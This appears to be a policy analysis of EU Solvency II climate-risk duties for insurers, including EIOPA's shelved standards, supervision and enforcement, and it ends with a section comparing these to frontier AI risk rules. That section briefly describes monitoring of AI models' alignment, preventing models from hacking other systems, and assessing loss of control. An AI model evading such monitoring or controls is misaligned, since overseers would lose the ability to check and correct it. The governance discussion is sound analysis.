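| Target | Limit holdings that could lose their value in the transition | Halve emissions per euro invested by 2030 | Manage transition risks that could harm solvency |
| Action | Cut holdings by a set percentage over a set period | Stop financing fossil fuels by a set date | Take steps to protect solvency, possibly including a change of investments |

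The two kinds of plan got mixed together during the negotiations, after some members of the European Parliament asked for transition plans. The negotiators dropped the explicit demand for a net-zero plan but kept some of the accompanying wording. As a result, Article 44(2b) concerns financial risk but directs insurers to the Climate Law, the EU's scientific advisers and "the achievement of the climate targets of the Union".

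An insurer can read these references to the EU's climate targets as a forecast of the policies that its investments and customers will face, or as targets it should itself help to meet. Using the targets as a forecast is a normal part of assessing transition risk. This reading suits a prudential law better, and EIOPA mostly adopted it. In the consultation paper, EIOPA wrote that supervising these risks should not mean assessing how effective an insurer's transition targets are. But the paper also states that the supervisor will need to assess whether the insurer's risk management strategy "is aligned with EU transition targets and milestones". A supervisor could easily use that sentence to press an insurer on its emissions.

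An insurer's effect on the world can also become a financial risk to the insurer. If it insures a heavy polluter, for instance, it may face lawsuits or lose customers. EIOPA therefore wanted insurers to consider their own impact too, but only as far as it affects their financial risks.

### What EIOPA's draft contained

Article 44(2c) required EIOPA to draft regulatory technical standards on four subjects: methods for managing sustainability risks, the contents of the plans, the supervision of the plans, and the parts of them that insurers must publish. EIOPA consulted on its draft from 4 December 2024, a week after Parliament and the Council signed the directive, to 26 February 2025.

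The draft began with a materiality assessment of all sustainability risks, including biodiversity loss and poor working conditions as well as climate change. It had three steps:

1. The insurer writes a "narrative", a description of its business and of the long-term developments that could affect it, such as a path of emissions or a change in policy.
2. It identifies what drives each risk and how the risk would reach its balance sheet, for example as higher claims or falling asset prices.
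3. It examines its exposure, now and in the future, by line of business, economic sector and region.

Like the optional guidance of 2022, the draft left the threshold for materiality to the insurer. In the explanatory part of the paper, EIOPA wrote that insurers should define and document "clear and quantifiable" thresholds, but the draft article required them to document only the assumptions behind their classification. EIOPA also wanted insurers to assess their risks before and after reinsurance, to see how much they depended on it. For Valley, the assessment before reinsurance could reveal a flood risk that doesn't show in its results after reinsurance.

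EIOPA had said it would take the results of its 2024 monitoring exercise into account, so a final version could have addressed the uneven materiality assessments found in that exercise.

For each material risk, the insurer next had to assess the financial impact under at least two scenarios. For climate change, these scenarios had to be in line with the ones it used for Article 45a, so it could do much of the work once and use it in both the plan and the ORSA. The draft also defined the time horizons, which Article 45a leaves open. EIOPA compared several existing definitions before it chose its own:

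| Text | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIOPA's opinion (2021) | 5–10 years | 30 years | 80 years |
| Example in EIOPA's guidance (2022) | 1–5 years | 5–10 years | 10 years or more |
| EU standards for company sustainability reports | Up to 1 year | Up to 5 years | More than 5 years |
| Draft guidelines for banks | 1–3 years | 3–5 years | At least 10 years |
| EIOPA's draft standards (2024) | 1–5 years | 5–15 years | At least 15 years |

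The horizons also had to include the EU's target years of 2030 and 2050, so a plan written in 2027 would have had to cover at least 23 years. These horizons formally applied only to the plan, but the plan and the ORSA had to use matching climate scenarios, so an insurer could hardly have used a ten-year scenario in the ORSA and a 23-year scenario in the plan.

EIOPA proposed ten metrics that insurers would have to calculate where relevant. A property insurer would report its losses and the sums it insures by hazard and region. Insurers would also report their investments in carbon-intensive sectors and the greenhouse gas emissions they finance. Other metrics were much less closely related to an insurer's solvency, such as the average ratio of women to men on the boards of the companies it invests in. All ten describe the insurer's current position. Forward-looking metrics, such as expected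 yearly losses under each scenario or the share of a market likely to become uninsurable, were optional. EIOPA chose this split because insurers can take most of the current figures from existing reports. As a result, the most comparable figures in the plans would describe the present, although the plans are supposed to address future risks.

Insurers had to set quantifiable targets for their material risks over all three horizons, in line with the risk they were willing to take. Climate targets had to refer "at a minimum" to those in the Climate Law, which brought back the confusion between risk plans and transition plans. Insurers also had to explain how each planned action would contribute to a target and what they would do if they missed it.

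The draft required insurers to repeat the materiality and financial assessments at least every three years, and sooner if their risks changed significantly. They would send the plan to their supervisor as part of their regular reports and publish parts of it, including its targets, metrics and scenarios. This would have made insurers' climate analysis considerably more open than the directive alone does.

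The draft let small and non-complex insurers and captives publish less. They could also use qualitative methods to assess the financial impact of material risks, provided that they planned to improve their methods and data. Valley would therefore have had to analyse how a changing climate might affect its finances. The draft thus offered a low-cost way to close part of the gap left by the exemption in Article 45a.

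### Who objected, and who approved?

The insurance industry mainly wanted flexibility and less duplication. Insurance Europe's *Solvency II sustainability risk plans* calls the work insurers already do the logical starting point for the plans. The federation pointed out that insurers have had to manage sustainability risks since August 2022 and that assessing the risks of the move to net zero is similar to analysing climate scenarios in the ORSA. It suggested that each insurer compare its existing work with the new duty and fill any gaps.

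The German association GDV objected that EIOPA was consulting on new requirements just as the Commission proposed to simplify the EU's laws on sustainability reporting and due diligence. It called this seemingly paradoxical and explained that changes in political priorities take time to reach the technical level of EU regulation. In early 2025, EIOPA was carrying out a political compromise from 2023, but the Commission's priorities had since changed.

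The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms, asked for substantial changes to the draft. It considered the draft poorly aligned with Solvency II and other EU directives, and expected insurers to have considerable difficulty implementing it (IIF, 2025).

The campaign group ShareAction welcomed the draft, including its treatment of transition planning and of insurers' own impact. But it urged EIOPA to take a truly long-term view, and warned that the Commission's simplification package could weaken both disclosure and its link to plans for reducing emissions. The European actuaries' association (AAE) broadly supported the draft but raised some concerns. Its *Consultation on the RTS for the management of sustainability risks* (2025) backs principles-based standards that are proportionate to the risks.

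EIOPA had promised a report with a revised draft and its response to the comments but never published one, so its only answers to the critics are the arguments it had already made in the consultation paper. On duplication, it argued that insurers were already expected to meet the draft's requirements, since the directive and the 2022 rules covered the management of sustainability risks. On the burden of reporting, it had followed the structure of the CSRD so that insurers could reuse the same information.

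The first answer is only partly convincing. Insurers already had to identify and manage these risks, and the draft's basic steps follow from that duty, but no earlier Solvency II rule required every insurer to calculate a common list of metrics on biodiversity, working conditions and corporate governance. Insurance Europe's suggestion also has a weakness, because many insurers in the 2024 exercise still struggled with long time horizons and data, and a plan built only on their existing work could have the same gaps.

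### Why the Commission shelved the standards

On 1 October 2025, the Commission told EIOPA and the other EU financial authorities by letter that it would not adopt 115 "non-essential" Level 2 acts before 1 October 2027. According to Linklaters' *European Commission delays Level 2 acts in sustainable finance legislation*, these include the standards on sustainability risk plans, which the Commission had been due to adopt in the first half of 2026.

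The Commission gave general reasons for the postponement. Laws passed in the previous parliamentary term had empowered it to adopt around 430 Level 2 measures in financial services. The European Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025) argues that so many measures can make the rules costly and complex for firms and take up much of Parliament's and the Council's time. It describes the postponement as a quick, pragmatic way to simplify. It does not discuss EIOPA's draft or explain why the contents of a plan that insurers must produce can be left undefined.

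EIOPA then stopped work on the standards, at least in public. Under Article 44(2c), it had to submit its draft to the Commission by 29 January 2026. In August 2026, someone asked EIOPA where the overdue standards were. EIOPA (2026) replied that the Commission had deprioritised them "and therefore no final report has been published". Other parts of the Solvency II review went ahead. Less than seven weeks after the Commission's letter, EIOPA published its *Final Report on draft RTS on liquidity risk management plans* (2025), which covers another new kind of plan the directive requires.

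The European Commission's letter could not change the directive, so EIOPA's mandate remained in force after its deadline passed. The Commission said it would propose amending or repealing mandates with legal deadlines when it next revised the laws that contain them. It did not say when it would next revise Solvency II, and EIOPA mentioned only the postponement in its August 2026 answer. It is therefore unclear whether any proposal from 2026 would amend or repeal this mandate. The Commission also did not promise to adopt the standards once the postponement ends on 1 October 2027, eight months after insurers' duty begins.

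The rules for banks show how much the choice of legal instrument matters. The legislators gave the European Banking Authority an almost identical task, but asked it to write guidelines, which did not have to cover supervision or disclosure and did not need the Commission's approval. When EIOPA published its own draft, the banking authority was already aiming to finish its guidelines by early 2025. For insurers, the legislators chose technical standards, which the Commission could choose not to adopt.

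### What the simplification of reporting law changes

As part of the same simplification agenda, the EU has also cut back and delayed the sustainability laws that the risk plans are supposed to match. According to *What's Another Year 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Arthur Cox, Parliament and the Council adopted an amending directive, Omnibus I, that narrows the scope of both the CSRD and the CSDDD. It also removes the CSDDD's duty to adopt a climate transition plan and delays companies' first compliance with that law to July 2029. An earlier directive had already postponed CSRD reporting by two years for companies due to start after the first group.

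These changes leave in place the duty to draw up a risk plan under Solvency II. They affect the duty to keep that plan consistent with a published transition plan, which applies only where an insurer discloses sustainability information under the EU's reporting law. An insurer that falls outside the narrower scope, and does not report for some other reason, has no published transition plan to match, so Omnibus I largely ends the confusion between the two plans for that insurer.

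The loss of data may matter more, because EIOPA designed many of its metrics assuming that insurers could take figures on emissions, working conditions and dependence on nature from other companies' sustainability reports. If fewer companies report, insurers will have to ask companies directly for the data, buy it or use estimates.

The Commission is also simplifying the content of the reports. It asked EIOPA to comment on new draft reporting standards from its technical adviser, EFRAG. EIOPA's *Opinion to the European Commission on EFRAG's technical advice* (2026) examines whether insurers would still get the company data they need and whether the new standards would fit the sustainability risk rules in Solvency II. EIOPA published the opinion in February, a few weeks after the deadline for its own standards on sustainability risk management had passed.

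### What insurers must do without the standards

The duty in Article 44(2b) will apply even without the technical standards. Linklaters describes a similar delay in another area of sustainable finance, where firms must still comply with the main law but have to decide for themselves how to do so, and their approaches could diverge. The same reasoning applies to risk plans. Two insurers with the same flood exposure could choose different horizons and measures, and neither would clearly be breaking the law.

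Some elements that Parliament and the Council wanted may also not be binding yet. The directive mentions "specific timelines and intermediate quantifiable targets and milestones" only in its instructions to EIOPA. Until the Commission adopts the standards, an insurer could argue that it needs targets for the short, medium and long term but no milestones between them. Estuary's milestones for 2030 and 2040 would still be good practice, because without them its board might not discover until 2050 that it had missed its target.

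The postponement makes the duty lighter in some ways and potentially heavier in others. Insurers no longer face the ten compulsory metrics or the long list of items to publish, but they have also lost the draft's limits on what they had to do. The draft required targets only for material risks, whereas Article 44(2b) requires a plan with quantifiable targets and contains no explicit materiality test. Counsel, the legal expenses and dental insurer with little climate exposure, might have needed no climate target under the draft. Now it has to rely on the general principle of proportionality, and its supervisor may not agree. Valley has lost the explicit permission to use qualitative methods, though proportionality should usually still allow them.

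Insurers can still use EIOPA's draft as an informal template, especially for the order of the steps and the time horizons. But the draft has no legal force, and EIOPA never resolved the objections to it. EIOPA could also issue its own guidance, but this may not be a priority. According to Legal 500's *EIOPA's 2027 Supervisory Reset* (2026), EIOPA is postponing lower-impact work because its resources have not kept pace with its growing list of tasks.

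The gap is clearest in the disclosure rules. Article 51, as EIOPA quotes it from the text Parliament adopted in April 2024, requires the part of the solvency report for market professionals to include "the elements referred to in Article 44(2c), point (d)". Point (d) instructs EIOPA to specify, "in accordance with Article 51", which parts of the plan insurers must disclose, rather than listing the elements itself. The two articles therefore refer to each other, and the standards that should have supplied the list do not exist.

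The quantifiable targets are the one exception, because point (d) names them and Article 44(2d) separately requires insurers to publish them every year. Estuary would have to publish its target of reducing the share of its insured value in the flood area to 20% by 2050. It would not clearly have to publish the map that defines the area, the scenario behind the target or the €14 million yearly loss that would remain in that scenario even if it met the target. Without these, readers could follow Estuary's progress towards 20% but could not judge whether 20% is enough. Insurers also have a reason to choose targets they are sure to meet, because outsiders can spot a missed target more easily than a weak one.

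## How will the duty be interpreted and enforced?

Once national law contains Article 45a, a supervisor can treat missing climate scenarios as a breach of that law. Under EIOPA's 2021 opinion, it could only argue that an ORSA without them failed to assess the insurer's long-term risks properly. The change helps supervisors most when an insurer admits a material exposure but refuses to analyse it. It helps much less when an insurer calls its exposure immaterial or produces a weak analysis, because the law largely leaves open what counts as material and how good the analysis must be.

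### What guidance remains

The 2021 opinion is still the main official text on what supervisors should expect from climate scenarios in an ORSA. EIOPA lists it on its website and does not appear to have announced any plan to revise or withdraw it. In its July 2025 statement on its monitoring results, EIOPA did not explain how the opinion will fit with Article 45a, although the amended directive was already in force.

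The opinion and Article 45a are mostly compatible, because the opinion interprets general ORSA duties that still apply. They conflict where the opinion is more flexible. For example, the opinion would let an insurer replace the 2°C threshold with a better-suited pair of temperatures, which would break the law. The opinion remains useful on points that Article 45a leaves open, such as how to judge materiality, how far ahead to look and what to write in the ORSA report.

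EIOPA could update the opinion without replacing it, as it is already doing with another opinion from 2021. In April 2026 it consulted on a new annex to its opinion on reinsurance and similar techniques, because national supervisors had found structures that needed further guidance, according to the Irish law firm Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026). An annex on materiality would suit the climate opinion for much the same reason.

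Article 45a has no mandate of its own for technical standards, so the law does not oblige EIOPA to write any. In July 2026, EIOPA (2026) announced that it had delivered all the legal instruments required of it under the Solvency II review, although it never delivered the shelved standards on sustainability risk plans.

The delegated regulation that the Commission adopted on 29 October 2025 affects climate scenarios indirectly, by setting conditions for performing an ORSA only every two years. Estuary, the invented insurer with €300 million of premiums, is small enough to apply for this relief. With annual ORSAs, it can analyse its scenarios in 2027, 2030 and 2033. With the relief, it performs ORSAs in 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2033, and to stay within the three-year limit it would have to include the scenarios in all four or run an extra analysis in between. The relief could therefore reduce the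 number of ORSAs from seven to four but increase the number of scenario analyses from three to four.

The relief also gives supervisors some leverage. One condition for approval is that the supervisor is satisfied with the insurer's last ORSA, so an insurer could lose the two-yearly cycle over a careless climate analysis.

### Fewer guidelines on the ORSA

In April 2026, EIOPA (2026) proposed to shorten thirteen sets of guidelines, including its general guidelines on the ORSA. It had already streamlined nine sets and aimed to make its Solvency II guidelines at least 25% shorter where possible. *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for the European actuaries' association, puts the proposed deletions at around 83 of the 294 guidelines in the thirteen sets, or 28%. EIOPA's reasons were that the revised law already covers the content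 or that the practice is already embedded.

EIOPA also considered proposals for new guidelines but saw no major gaps that needed immediate action, so it apparently did not regard the undefined terms in Article 45a as urgent. It may review its guidelines again as part of a wider check of the rulebook.

The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) supports simplification but objects to the second reason for deletion, arguing that a practice may be well established because a guideline exists. If EIOPA removes the guideline, the practice could weaken as supervisors change staff and forget why they adopted it. National practices could then diverge, and insurers might face more friction with supervisors than the guidelines caused.

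The association gave reasons for this but no examples of a practice that had decayed. Its detailed objections concern other subjects, such as internal models and the classification of own funds, and it did not comment on the ORSA guidelines. For climate scenarios, Article 45a will partly meet the concern, because insurers will have to keep analysing them whatever EIOPA deletes. But the expectations about the quality of that analysis come from EIOPA's opinion. If EIOPA withdrew the opinion because most large insurers now use scenarios, the association's objection would apply fully, and EIOPA's findings show that the practice is still uneven.

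Insurers also defended some of the guidelines. Insurance Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) accepts the removal of text that duplicates the law, but notes that insurers' work does not decrease if the underlying duty remains. The federation was more worried about losing explanations of supposedly well-known processes. Small insurers and new entrants may still need these explanations, and firms that have built their procedures around a guideline may have to review those procedures and write off some of the cost. It also asked EIOPA to keep it clear how the ORSA feeds into strategic decisions.

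In 2020, the same federation had called EIOPA's draft climate opinion too prescriptive. The two positions are compatible because new guidance brings new costs, whereas insurers have already paid to comply with the old guidance and may lose some certainty when it disappears.

It is not clear how many of the 83 proposed deletions remained after the consultation, which closed on 8 July 2026. In late September, EIOPA reported that it had revised 25 sets of guidelines and shortened them by about a third, according to Inese's *Eiopa avanza en la reducción de cargas administrativas para el seguro*, a Spanish trade press article. The article does not list the sets, so they may or may not include a final version of the ORSA guidelines. In November, Dillon Eustace still described only the proposal. The firm expected the shorter guidelines to apply from 30 January 2027, and national authorities to update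 their own frameworks once EIOPA had finished shortening the guidelines. It also noted that EIOPA did not intend the cuts to lower supervisory expectations.

The guidelines on public disclosure are further along. EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Guidelines on reporting and disclosure* (2026) replaces the 2015 version from 30 January 2027. An insurer that publishes its 2026 solvency report in April 2027 will therefore follow the new guidelines. This slightly strengthens the case for including the climate statement in that first report, but the wording of national law will matter more.

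### Why national law comes first

Member states have until 29 January 2027 to transpose the directive, one day before the new rules apply. If a member state is late, its supervisor would be unable to enforce the directive directly against insurers, because the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987) that a public authority cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private party.

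If a country transposed the directive late, its supervisor would have to rely on the existing national rules on the ORSA. Courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as possible, but cannot create or increase criminal liability by doing so. An insurer in a country that transposed on time could therefore have a legal duty to analyse scenarios while a competitor in a late country still had only EIOPA's opinion to consider. The delegated regulation needs no transposition, so its conditions for conducting an ORSA every two years would apply in both countries.

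If a state remains late, the Commission can take it to court, which may lead to financial penalties, but this does little to improve supervision in the meantime.

Transposition also affects the penalties for an insurer that breaks the rules. EU banking law sets minimum standards for fines. For certain breaches, for example, the maximum fine must be at least 10% of a bank's yearly turnover. Solvency II has no comparable scale of fines and leaves them largely to national law, so two insurers in different member states that ignore Article 45a in the same way could face very different penalties. A member state can reduce other differences by clarifying the directive in its own law, for instance by setting a date for the first scenario analysis.

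### What can a supervisor do about a poor analysis?

Supervisors would normally discover a missing analysis through the supervisory review process under Article 36 of Solvency II. The review covers an insurer's governance, including its ORSA, and its ability to assess the risks it faces or might face. Supervisors must have the power to require the insurer to correct any weaknesses they find. Article 34 adds a general power to take preventive and corrective measures so that insurers comply with the law. Both articles predate the climate scenario duty.

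Suppose Estuary admits its flood exposure is material but refuses to run any scenarios. Under the opinion alone, its supervisor could still order it to improve its ORSA, but would have to argue that Estuary had failed in its general duty to assess long-term risks. Estuary could reply that it had studied a flood map and updated its five-year plan, and that the opinion was not binding. The supervisor might well win, since a five-year plan reveals little about a thirty-year risk, but the dispute would be about Estuary's choice of method.

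Under Article 45a, the supervisor needs to establish only that Estuary has a material exposure, does not qualify for the exemption and has missed the deadline for an analysis. Estuary has already admitted the exposure, and the other two points are easy to check, apart from the uncertainty about the first deadline. In other cases, the law makes less difference:

| What the insurer does | Under the opinion | Under Article 45a |
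|---|---|---|
| Admits a material exposure but runs no scenarios | Supervisor must argue that the ORSA is inadequate | Clear breach once the deadline has passed |
| Calls its exposure immaterial and gives no reasons | Supervisor can criticise the missing explanation | Breach, on the better reading of paragraph 1 |
| Calls its exposure immaterial and gives doubtful reasons | Dispute about judgement | Still a dispute about judgement |
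| Compares warming of 1.9°C and 2.1°C | Supervisor can criticise the narrow range | Probably a breach, but the law gives no figure |
| Uses a ten-year horizon | Supervisor can ask for a longer one | Uncertain, because "long-term" is undefined |
| Counts as small and non-complex, and runs no scenarios | Supervisor can expect a simple analysis if the risk is material | No breach |

Doubtful materiality assessments probably matter most in practice. In 2024, EIOPA found that countries with comparable exposures had reported different results, and suspected that insurers' methods were partly responsible. A supervisor that doubts an insurer's reasoning can still demand evidence and challenge the assumptions, as it could before, but Article 45a contains no threshold it could use to show that the conclusion is wrong.

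A supervisor cannot fine an insurer simply for ignoring an opinion. The insurer must have broken a legal duty, which the transposed Article 45a will create. But a vague duty is a poor basis for a fine, because a firm should be able to tell in advance what conduct is punishable. Supervisors will probably fine only clear breaches, such as a missing analysis, and address short horizons and narrow temperature ranges through discussion or orders to improve. Even a missing analysis could be hard to punish before 2030 if the insurer relies on the more generous reading of the first deadline.

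**Capital add-ons.** In exceptional circumstances, Article 37 lets a supervisor increase an insurer's SCR. One ground is that the insurer's risks differ significantly from the assumptions behind the SCR. That ground cannot easily cover a flood in 2055, because the SCR measures losses over one year. A second ground, poor governance, fits better. It applies if an insurer's governance falls significantly short of the directive's standards, this prevents the insurer from properly managing its risks, and other measures are unlikely to fix the shortcomings within a reasonable time.

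Article 45a is among the governance rules, so a failure to analyse scenarios can count towards this second ground. If the supervisor imposed an add-on of €15 million (an invented figure), Estuary's SCR would rise from €150 million to €165 million. Its own funds of €240 million would then cover about 145% of the requirement instead of 160%. Estuary would still be solvent but have less room to pay dividends or take on new business.

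The supervisor could not simply set the add-on at €24 million, the yearly loss in Estuary's hotter scenario. Article 45(7) rules out using the ORSA to calculate a capital requirement, and an add-on for poor governance must be proportionate to the risks that the shortcomings create. The supervisor must also review the add-on at least once a year and remove it when Estuary has fixed the shortcomings. An add-on is therefore a plausible response to an insurer that ignores its climate risks for years, but hardly to one that delivers its scenarios a few months late.

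Article 45a also puts more pressure on supervisors. Article 17 of EIOPA's founding regulation lets it investigate a national supervisor that appears to have breached EU law and recommend a remedy. If the supervisor does not comply, the Commission can issue a formal opinion. A supervisor did not breach EU law by disregarding EIOPA's 2021 opinion, but it might by never checking whether insurers comply with Article 45a. EIOPA would find it hard to prove a breach if the supervisor checked but was lenient.

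EIOPA's plans for 2027 suggest it will pay more attention to how supervisors apply the revised rules. A client alert on Legal 500 interprets the plans as a shift from designing rules to supervision, which it expects to become more focused rather than lighter. It lists exposure to natural catastrophes among the topics that common EU supervisory processes will cover. According to Inese's *Simplificar sin rebajar salvaguardias*, EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, has made resilience to climate risk one of her priorities for the year. Neither account mentions sanctions for omitting scenarios.

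### The limits of an authority's guidance

The Court of Justice examined the force of such guidance in *Fédération bancaire française* (case C-911/19), decided in July 2021. The European Banking Authority, EIOPA's counterpart for banks, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and oversee retail products. The French supervisor announced that it would comply with them and expected banks to do the same. The French banking federation challenged that announcement in France's highest administrative court, arguing that the European authority had exceeded its powers.

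The Court held that the guidelines were not binding, so nobody could bring a direct action before the EU courts to annul them. But a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid. An authority may issue guidelines only within the powers legislators have given it. The Court checked these limits in detail and concluded that the banking authority had stayed within them.

The judgment concerned guidelines, and EIOPA used an opinion for climate scenarios, so the reasoning applies only by analogy. It suggests that EIOPA could explain an existing duty but could not create a new one by calling it an interpretation. The opinion's general request for long-term analysis was fairly safe from challenge, since Article 45 already covered long-term risks. The two temperature scenarios were more open to challenge, because neither temperature follows from a general duty to assess risk.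 EIOPA reduced this risk by asking for the scenarios only "where appropriate" and by allowing other combinations. Article 45a removes this ground for challenge, since Parliament and the Council had the power to create a new duty.

### How the ECB enforced a guide

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, shows how much a supervisor can achieve without a specific law. In November 2020, it published a guide setting out thirteen expectations for how banks should manage climate-related and environmental risks. Like EIOPA's opinion, the guide was not binding.

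In 2022, the ECB reviewed banks' practices, found many of them inadequate and set deadlines. Banks had to complete a full assessment of how climate risks affected them by March 2023, include the risks in their governance, strategy and risk management by the end of 2023, and meet all remaining expectations, including those on capital planning and stress tests, by the end of 2024.

The ECB then sent binding decisions to more than twenty banks that had fallen behind, and in most cases threatened periodic penalty payments. These build up for each day a bank fails to comply, at up to 5% of its average daily turnover, for no more than six months.

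In November 2025, the ECB announced penalty payments of €187,650 for the Spanish bank Abanca. For 65 days in 2024, the bank had failed to comply with a decision requiring it to better assess whether its climate and environmental risks were material. That is about €2,900 a day, which is small for a bank of Abanca's size, so the embarrassment of a public announcement may have mattered more.

The ECB punished Abanca for breaching a decision addressed to the bank, not for ignoring the guide. It based that decision on banks' general legal duty to manage their risks. The explicit rules on environmental, social and governance risks in the EU's revised banking directive did not apply until January 2026, well after the breach.

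The ECB is also cutting back its guidance. In June 2026, Executive Board member Frank Elderson announced that the ECB would retire about 40 of the more than 130 documents it had reviewed, according to the Chinese news site 钛媒体 (*欧洲央行将取消40份银行监管文件，以减轻监管负担*).

### The British route

The UK also made its expectations stricter without a specific law on climate scenarios. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, published a short supervisory statement on climate risk in April 2019, two years before EIOPA's opinion. In December 2025 it replaced that statement with a much fuller one. The new statement took effect immediately, but the PRA gave firms six months to compare their practices with it before supervisors would ask for evidence.

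A supervisory statement does not bind firms by itself. It explains how the PRA expects them to meet its general rules, which are binding and include the British version of the ORSA. If a firm does not meet those expectations, the PRA can commission an expert review at the firm's expense, impose requirements on it or take action for a breach of the underlying rules.

The PRA can also revise its expectations much faster than the EU can amend a directive. It consulted on the new statement in April 2025 and published the final version about seven months later. The EU took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to the signed directive, and insurers then had another two years before the rules applied. The PRA writes most of its own binding rules under powers from Parliament, so if insurers neglected an expectation, it could turn that expectation into a rule without waiting for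 a new Act. EIOPA lacks this power and depends on the Commission or the legislators to make rules binding.

### Was a law needed for enforcement?

A law was not strictly necessary. The Abanca case shows that a supervisor can impose a financial penalty over climate risk under general duties, provided it first turns its expectation into a decision addressed to the firm. Article 36 already let national insurance supervisors take that first step, by ordering an insurer to correct a weak ORSA. The legislators cited no case of a supervisor trying this with climate scenarios and failing.

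But the ECB supervises the largest banks itself, so it could write the guide, inspect the banks and penalise them, whereas EIOPA wrote its opinion for the supervisors of thirty countries, who did not have to explain themselves if they disregarded it. Some pressed insurers hard and others were slower to develop their approach. A supervisor reluctant to argue about what a general duty means may be more willing to enforce an article that explicitly mentions the scenarios. Large insurers in every member state should at least have the same legal starting point.

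The law also reduces what supervisors can ask of some insurers. Under the opinion, a supervisor could press Valley, the small mutual in a flood-prone valley, for a simple scenario analysis. Article 45a(5) now exempts Valley, and its supervisor has little basis for withdrawing the exemption. A general duty, enforced by a determined supervisor, could have covered insurers that the specific duty exempts.

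Article 45a should make it rare for Estuary and other insurers above the size limits to have no scenario analysis. Supervisors will still have to deal with doubtful materiality assessments case by case. The ECB's decision against Abanca concerned this kind of assessment, and an insurance supervisor can likewise order an insurer to redo its assessment with better data by a fixed date. Whether missing that date leads to a fine will depend on national law.

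## Which duties to assess frontier AI risk already exist?

By December 2026, the EU and California had laws requiring developers of frontier AI to assess severe risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois is phasing in a similar one over 2027 and 2028. Other commitments are voluntary, including an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. All of these laws and commitments let companies set many of their own risk thresholds, much as Article 45a lets insurers judge what is material.

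### Voluntary commitments

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment, to define thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The commitments carry no penalty for companies that break them, and no authority has the job of checking compliance.

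In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and chooses tests that would show whether a model is close to having it. A model that reaches the capability threshold needs specified safeguards before release, and sometimes before further training. The company usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results itself.

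*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify how much risk the company would tolerate or specify which capabilities would make it pause development. The scores depend on the criteria the researchers chose, and they measure what companies wrote, so a company could be more careful or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

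A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic had also signed and which makes no exception for competition. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from the delay, and its rivals may build the dangerous model anyway.

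The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is one page long. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
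2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the controls.

The accord is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord also establishes no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's clean audit may mean much less than another's.

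The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord does not rule out its measures later becoming law. If they do, the United States will have moved from guidance to law, as EU insurance did. But EIOPA published its opinion, whereas in August 2026 the US government was still keeping its rulebook for frontier models private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). This made smaller AI developers unhappy and prevents outsiders from checking whether companies follow the rules.

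### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state, without the transposition into national law that the amended Solvency II Directive requires. Its strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

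Article 55 gives these providers four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that could come from the model's development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The article doesn't list the risks to assess or explain how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic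 risks, such as risks to fundamental rights.

For each risk, the signatory first describes how the model could cause harm. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with a safety margin. Before release, it sends a report with its results and reasons to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The code normally also requires independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

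The method is close to an insurer's materiality assessment followed by a scenario analysis, and it has a similar weakness. Each signatory defines its own tiers, so one could accept a test result that another would find unacceptable. The code limits this freedom more than Article 45a limits an insurer's, because a signatory must justify its tiers to the AI Office and cannot skip any of the four named risks by calling it immaterial.

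### What signing the code brings

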